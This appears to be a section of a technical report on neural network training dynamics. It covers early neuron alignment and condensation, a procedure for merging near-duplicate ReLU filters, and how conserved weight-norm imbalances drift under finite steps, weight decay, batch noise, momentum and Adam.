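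Stochastic gradient descent from small initial weights provably brings every neuron close to θ or −θ, with high probability. In a run with 1,000 neurons, all were within 3 degrees of one of these directions from step 4,340 onwards, before the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ at step 6,440. In 60 further runs, with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the neurons always aligned before the network fitted the data.

Neurons can spread into more directions during training when their existing directions leave errors that other directions can reduce. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* shows this with 100 neurons and a target built from four ReLUs. The neurons first gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued. RoyChowdhury and colleagues similarly saw large groups of filters form during the first sharp drop in the loss, after which the filters in each group gradually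 became more distinct.

However, early alignment can also remove directions that training needs later. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of data sets with three examples. One data set has the inputs (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these exactly, but from a small initialisation, all active neurons with positive outgoing weights align with (0, 1). They are then active on all three examples, so together they can only compute a linear function of these inputs, and the best one outputs 0.7 for each.

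The remaining errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and their contributions to the gradient for these neurons cancel. A positive neuron active on only one of the outer examples could still reduce the loss, but none is left. A negative neuron could lower the output in the middle, but its responses at the two outer points add up to at least twice its response in the middle, so it would raise the loss there at least as much as it lowered it in the middle. Training therefore stops at this poor fit however wide the network is. Width helped in XOR detection because different neurons learned different patterns, whereas here all the positive neurons converge to one direction.

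### Large starts and weight decay

Large initial weights suppress clustering because the errors disappear before the neurons have turned far, which is known as lazy training. A balanced neuron turns at a speed of at most ‖D‖, and D shrinks with the errors. If ‖D‖ starts at 1 and falls as e^{−100t}, the neuron can turn by at most 0.01 radians in total, or about half a degree.

Weight decay can bring clustering back later in training. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained 200 ReLU neurons from large initial weights on four data points. The training error reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the directions were still widely spread. The neurons then shrank until about epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 they had formed tight groups.

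Weight decay directly shortens a weight vector without turning it. But it also prevents an exact fit, and the remaining errors keep turning the neurons' weight vectors. The resulting late clustering is not purely an implicit bias, because weight decay is an explicit penalty.

### Finding and merging duplicates

The following procedure for ReLU layers is based on that of RoyChowdhury and colleagues, with separate handling of biases and inactive neurons:

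1. Set aside neurons that are inactive on every example. Write each remaining filter as one vector, including all its input channels and its bias.
2. Divide the inner product of each pair of vectors by the product of their lengths. This is their cosine similarity.
3. Link the pairs above a threshold such as 0.95 and treat each connected group as a set of candidates.
4. Divide each vector by its length and multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number, which leaves the function unchanged.
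5. Replace each group with its average vector and add up the outgoing weights.
6. Compare the network's outputs and test accuracy before and after.

In the dense networks tested, merging near-duplicate filters removed most first-layer neurons with less loss of accuracy than deleting the filters with the smallest norms. In the convolutional networks, deleting low-norm filters worked as well as merging, or better.

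Several things can go wrong:

- Filters in one group can have very different lengths, so skipping step 4 changes the function. If the filters w and 2w have outgoing weights 3 and 1, the merged neuron needs an outgoing weight of 5 on w, not 4.
- Links can chain together. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so two filters linked only through a third can be 52 degrees apart. The group counts in the table may therefore overstate the number of duplicates.
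- Short filters can match by chance. Among 120 random filters with nine entries each, one would expect about one pair with a cosine above 0.9 and about 19 pairs above 0.8. Comparing with the network's own starting weights guards against this.
- If the weights and bias of one tanh neuron are the negatives of another's, the two are redundant, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With a ReLU, opposite filters respond to different inputs and should stay separate.
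- Different filters can produce similar outputs on the actual data. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares activations, after subtracting each neuron's mean, and also requires two neurons to be active on nearly the same samples.
- Equal filters may receive different inputs. In a depthwise convolution, each filter processes its own channel, so merging two equal filters would lose information. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) found that a reduced version of the ConvNeXt image network was almost as accurate on ImageNet with only eight fixed filter shapes, but this means that channels can share a shape, not that they are duplicates.
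- Neurons that represent similar concepts may still do different jobs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of zebra stripes and the stripes of a boarfish, which a model has to tell apart if it recognises both animals.

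## Testing the conserved quantities in a real training run

The predictions in the earlier sections rely on quantities that stay constant under gradient flow. Practical training takes finite steps on random batches, often with weight decay, momentum or an optimiser such as Adam, and all of these can change them. One can measure the change cheaply, because the quantities depend only on the weights:

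1. Compute each quantity before training and at regular intervals. Use 64-bit arithmetic, because an imbalance is often a small difference between two large numbers.
2. Divide its change by its starting value. If the layers start almost balanced, divide by the sum of their squared norms instead, or a tiny drift will look enormous.
3. Repeat the run with half the step size and twice as many steps, so that training gets about equally far. The change in a conserved quantity should halve, while other quantities should change about as much as before.
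4. Log a comparison quantity that training should change, such as the sum of two squared norms whose difference is conserved. If the sum has not moved either, the run was too short to test anything.

### Finite steps

In the model abx, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. One step of size η replaces a with a − ηgb and b with b − ηga. When we square these and subtract, the terms in ηgab cancel, and

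new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

The imbalance therefore shrinks when η|g| is below √2 and grows when η|g| is larger. The shrinking stops when g reaches zero, so training usually ends before the weights are balanced. In the earlier example, which starts at (2, 0.1) with target 1, the imbalance falls over the whole run by 0.08% with η = 0.01, by 1% with η = 0.1 and by 17% with η = 0.4.

*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) derives the corresponding rule for a product of more than two numbers. For each pair of factors, the rule multiplies g by the product of all the other factors.

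There is also an exact rule for larger networks. Most of the conserved quantities in this report are quadratic, Q(θ) = θᵀAθ with a symmetric matrix A. Conservation under gradient flow means that the first-order change is zero, so one step changes Q by exactly

η²Q(∇L)

Each step of gradient descent changes a conserved difference of squared norms by η² times the same difference for the gradients. One can log this predicted change at every step, using the batch gradient if training uses batches. If the running total differs from the measured drift by more than rounding error, something other than plain gradient descent is changing the weights. Conserved linear quantities, such as the sum of the weights before a softmax, do not drift.

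With vectors or matrices, finite steps can also create an imbalance. In the model uvx, take u = 1 and v = (1, 0), which are balanced, and suppose the loss gradient with respect to uv is (0, 1). A step of size 0.1 leaves u at 1 and moves v to (1, −0.1), so u² − ‖v‖² becomes −0.01.

Marcotte and colleagues (2025) prove a general bound on drift under stochastic gradient descent. If the average squared gradient norm never exceeds C, then after k steps of size η the expected drift in a difference of squared norms is at most Cη²k. If the step size shrinks like 1/k, the expected drift stays bounded however long training runs. Deep networks do not always satisfy the assumption about the gradients, so one has to check it during the run.

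Tests of the bound used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, with CIFAR10 images and step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005. The drift in the conserved quantities grew with the square of the step size, as predicted, but each run lasted only 50 steps. The drift scaled the same way for the query and key matrices of a transformer trained on film reviews.

### Language models and vision transformers

Tran and colleagues ran longer tests on more recent architectures. They trained small Qwen-3-type language models on WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank, and vision transformers on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. For each they used three step sizes and ten random seeds, and averaged the relative change over all the conserved quantities of a block.

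The error grew roughly linearly with the number of steps and was larger for larger step sizes. On ImageNet and WikiText-103, comparison quantities such as QᵀQ + KᵀK changed much more than conserved quantities such as QᵀQ − KᵀK, which is good evidence for the conservation laws.

These experiments are weaker evidence about how well the laws hold in ordinary training. The language models had 12 layers of width 192, and all runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay. Most of the step sizes were also very small. In the main WikiText-103 runs, the largest step size was 0.00001, so 15,000 steps amount to a gradient-flow time of at most 0.15. That time reached at most about 0.2 in the CIFAR10 runs and about 19 in the ImageNet runs.

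The paper reports the same linear growth for the gate sum in mixtures of experts that normalise sigmoids, which it tested with larger step sizes, from 0.01 to 0.05. The earlier counterexample showed that this sum is not conserved. Linear growth does not show whether a sum is conserved, because a quantity that is not conserved can also change roughly linearly. The effect of step size does distinguish the two cases, because after the same number of steps, making the step size five times larger should multiply the change by about 25 if the sum is conserved and by about 5 if it is not. The paper describes the error as increasing in proportion to the learning rate, which, taken literally, fits a sum that is not conserved.

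### Steps near the limit of stability

Gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η, and this also limits the imbalance. For the model ab with target 1, the largest curvature at a solution is √(λ² + 4), where λ is the imbalance. With η = 0.5, the curvature limit is 4, so training can settle only where |λ| is at most 3.46.

Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) would end with λ = 3.99, which is too large. With η = 0.5, gradient descent overshoots the target several times. Each overshoot shrinks the imbalance, and the run ends with λ near 2.07. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) describes balancing in general as moving towards flatter minima.

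What happens in larger models is less clear. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (2023) argues that balancing depends on the regularity of the objective as well as on a large step size. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies linear networks with several parallel pathways, where the imbalance is between pathways rather than layers. It proves that, near the balanced minimum, every two steps reduce this imbalance as long as the curvature stays close to 2/η. Its description of the slow drift over many steps is a formal calculation rather than a proof.

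### Weight decay

Weight decay at rate c multiplies the weights by 1 − ηc at every step, in addition to the gradient step. A quadratic conserved quantity then changes according to

new Q = (1 − ηc)²Q + η²Q(∇L)

If the second term is negligible, Q shrinks exponentially. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.0005, each step multiplies Q by about 0.9999, so the imbalance halves in about 6,900 steps, or about 18 passes through CIFAR10 with batches of 128 images. To test a conservation law in a run with weight decay, one can divide Q by (1 − ηc)^{2k} after k steps and check whether the result stays constant.

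If training with weight decay reaches a stationary point, the layers there are exactly balanced. For a stationary point of the model ab,

a ∂L/∂a − b ∂L/∂b + c(a² − b²) = 0

The first two terms cancel by symmetry, so a² = b². The same argument works for every quadratic law that comes from a symmetry.

Lindsey and Menon (2025) explain this geometrically in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*. They prove that, among all choices of square layers with the same full-rank end-to-end matrix, those with the smallest total squared norm are exactly the balanced ones. For ab = 1, these are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the points of the hyperbola nearest to the origin.

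They then study a flow that reduces the squared norm while keeping the end-to-end matrix fixed. Along this flow, every imbalance matrix decays as e^{−2t} for any depth and any end-to-end matrix, the same rate as under weight decay with c = 1. Weight decay also moves the weights in directions that change the end-to-end matrix, but this movement preserves the imbalance, just as the loss gradient does. All the balancing under weight decay therefore comes from movement that doesn't change the network's function.

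### Measurements on VGG-16

The most realistic test of these formulas is still the one by Kunin and colleagues in *Neural Mechanics*. They trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a step size of 0.1, batches of 256 images and several levels of weight decay. This corresponds to a gradient-flow time of about 3,900, far longer than in the main transformer tests. They compared three kinds of quantity with their equations:

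- The sums of weights before the softmax decayed smoothly as e^{−ct}. One can predict this curve before training starts, because it does not depend on the data.
- With batch normalisation, the squared norm of a channel's incoming weights grew steadily when there was no weight decay. The gradient is perpendicular to these weights, so every finite step makes them longer. With weight decay, the norm could rise and fall.
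- Without batch normalisation, the differences between the squared norms of the fourth and fifth convolutional layers followed complicated curves. Strong weight decay made them shrink exponentially to zero.

The predicted and measured curves matched almost perfectly, which confirms how the drift arises. For the second and third kinds of quantity, however, the formula uses gradient norms measured during the run, so one could not have predicted those curves from the starting weights.

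The equation for batch normalisation also shows where the growth and decay of the weight norm cancel. At that point, the weight vector turns by about √(2ηc) radians per step. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree, whatever the data.

### Random batches

Batch noise has no first-order effect on a conserved quantity, but the second-order effect, η²Q(∇L), does not average to zero. In the model ab, the slope g varies from batch to batch, and on average a step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²E[g²], where E[g²] is the mean of g² over batches. This mean stays positive at the minimum unless the model fits every example exactly, so the imbalance keeps shrinking after the loss has levelled off.

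Suppose the inputs are 1 or −1, the targets contain noise of variance 1, and each batch has 100 examples. At the minimum, g then has variance 0.01, and with η = 0.1 the imbalance halves in about 6,900 steps, as it did in the weight decay example. The halving time grows in proportion to the batch size.

With more inputs, the noise usually pushes the weights towards a nonzero imbalance. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider all the settings reachable by rescaling the layers against each other. They prove that exactly one of these settings has zero average drift, except in special cases, and that the drift always points towards this setting, which they call the noise equilibrium. Without weight decay, this equilibrium is the setting where the gradient noise in the two layers is equally strong, and it does not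 depend on the starting weights.

Suppose the model uvx has m uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and its targets have independent noise. The noise in the gradient for u is then proportional to ‖v‖², and the total noise in the gradient for v is proportional to m·u², so ‖v‖² = m·u² at equilibrium. With four inputs, ‖v‖ ends up at twice |u|, and weights that start balanced would drift out of balance.

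In experiments on two-layer linear networks, Ziyin and colleagues found that the layers reached equal norms only if the inputs had the same variance in all directions. In matrix factorisation, stochastic gradient descent ended close to the predicted equilibrium, while full-batch training from the same start ended far from it. The equilibrium can be at a flatter or sharper minimum, depending on the data, so noise does not always have the flattening effect of large steps.

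How soon this matters depends on the step size divided by the batch size. If the ratio is large, the weights reach the equilibrium early and follow it during training. If it is small, most of the drift comes after the loss has stopped falling. A model that fits every training example exactly has no gradient noise left, so its weights may stop moving before they reach the equilibrium.

*Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of noise as a geometric correction to the loss. The correction is large where a small rescaling moves the weights a long way. For a model that computes the product ab, it is proportional to log(a² + b²), which is smallest at |a| = |b| among all settings with the same product. Aladrah and colleagues trained a ReLU network, an attention head and a matrix factorisation from imbalanced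 initial weights, and in all three the ratios of the norms moved to about 1.

Their derivation assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction, but batch noise has no component along the symmetry direction. Noise that was equally strong in a and b would leave the average imbalance a² − b² unchanged, so the assumption does not explain why these models become balanced. Equal norms are also not a resting point of plain gradient descent for a ReLU neuron with several inputs and one outgoing weight. When the norms are equal, a step either increases ‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖² or leaves it unchanged. A ratio of exactly 1 would therefore need some other influence, such as weight decay.

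### Momentum

Momentum gives the weights inertia, so the differences of squared norms are no longer conserved, even for infinitely small steps with a fixed amount of friction. In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte and colleagues find that momentum reduces the number of conservation laws from r(r + 1)/2 to r(r − 1)/2 in a two-layer linear network with r hidden units, if r is small enough, and from r to zero in a two-layer ReLU network.

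The laws that survive in linear networks come from rotations of the hidden units, which gave no conserved quantity under gradient flow. With one input, one output and two hidden units, and no friction, the conserved quantity is

u₁ du₂/dt − u₂ du₁/dt + v₁ dv₂/dt − v₂ dv₁/dt

This is the total angular momentum of the weights. With friction, it decays exponentially at a known rate. We learn little from it in practice, because training normally starts with zero velocity, so the angular momentum stays zero.

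Losing the other laws matters less if the friction is strong. Momentum with coefficient β moves the weights about as far as plain gradient descent with step size η/(1 − β). But while the gradient changes slowly, successive moves add up, and the drift per step is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times that of plain gradient descent with this larger step size, or 19 times for β = 0.9. Drift from independent batch noise does not increase in this way.

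Kunin and colleagues tested momentum on VGG-16 with η = 0.1 and c = 0.005. The sums of weights before the softmax decayed smoothly with β = 0 and β = 0.9, but oscillated with β = 0.99. This agrees with the update rule, which makes such a sum oscillate if ηc exceeds (1 − √β)². Here ηc is 0.0005, which is below the threshold for β = 0.9 (about 0.0026) but above the threshold for β = 0.99 (about 0.000025).

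### Adam and other optimisers

Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. The simplified version discussed earlier, which uses only the sign of each gradient, conserves |a| − |b| in the model ab but not the usual imbalance a² − b². Starting from (a, b) = (2, 0.1) with target 1, the imbalance rises from 3.99 to about 5.24, however small the steps are.

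No equivalent conservation law is known for the full Adam algorithm. *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* (2026), which models Adam as a system with inertia and memory, leaves the search for conserved quantities to future work.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) examines whether training a factorisation UVᵀ still produces the same product if we rotate its hidden units at the start. Gradient descent does produce the same product, with or without momentum, as do Muon and Shampoo, two optimisers that treat each weight matrix as a whole. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor generally produce a different one.

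An optimiser can pass this test without conserving the imbalance. Muon replaces each gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all 1. In the model ab, that leaves only the sign of the gradient, so Muon changes a² − b² just as simplified Adam does. A variant that Singh calls scalar-Adam divides all updates by the same number. Without momentum and in the limit of small steps, this changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path, so all the conservation laws still hold.

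The choice of optimiser also affected the solutions. Singh trained 40 × 40 factorisations to recover a rank-3 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Adam's solutions had a relative error of 0.57 and an effective rank of 14.5, compared with 0.20 and 5.4 for scalar-Adam. In matrix completion on satellite and aerial images, scalar-Adam's solutions approached those of gradient descent as the step size shrank, while Adam's levelled off at least 293 times as far away. Predictions of low rank from gradient flow may therefore fail for a network trained with Adam, even with tiny steps.

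Singh also proposes a test for attention heads that does not require a known conserved quantity. It compares two copies of a network trained on the same batches. Before training, each head's query and key matrices are rotated together in one copy, which leaves its function unchanged. A second pair, which differs only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷, shows how far rounding errors alone can separate two runs. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the original and rotated copies separated at the first step with Adam, and their query-key products ended 56% apart. With plain gradient descent and scalar-Adam, they stayed as close as rounding allowed. Singh removed biases and query-key normalisation to make the symmetry exact.

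The table lists the signs to look for in a log. "Equal training time" means the step size times the number of steps is the same.

| Departure from gradient flow | Effect on the imbalance | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | Changes by η²Q(∇L) per step; usually shrinks in the model ab | At equal training time, halving the step size halves the drift |
| Steps near the stability limit | Shrinks in the model ab until the curvature is below 2/η | The loss oscillates while the imbalance falls |
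| Weight decay | Shrinks as e^{−2ct} | A straight line on a logarithmic plot, with the same slope for every pair of layers |
| Random batches | Moves towards a noise equilibrium, which is often not zero | The drift continues after the loss levels off, and is slower with larger batches |
| Momentum | Drifts faster, by up to 19 times for β = 0.9 | The drift increases with β; with weight decay and β near 1, sums of weights before a softmax oscillate |
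| Adam and sign-based methods | Not conserved, even with tiny steps | At equal training time, halving the step size hardly changes the drift |
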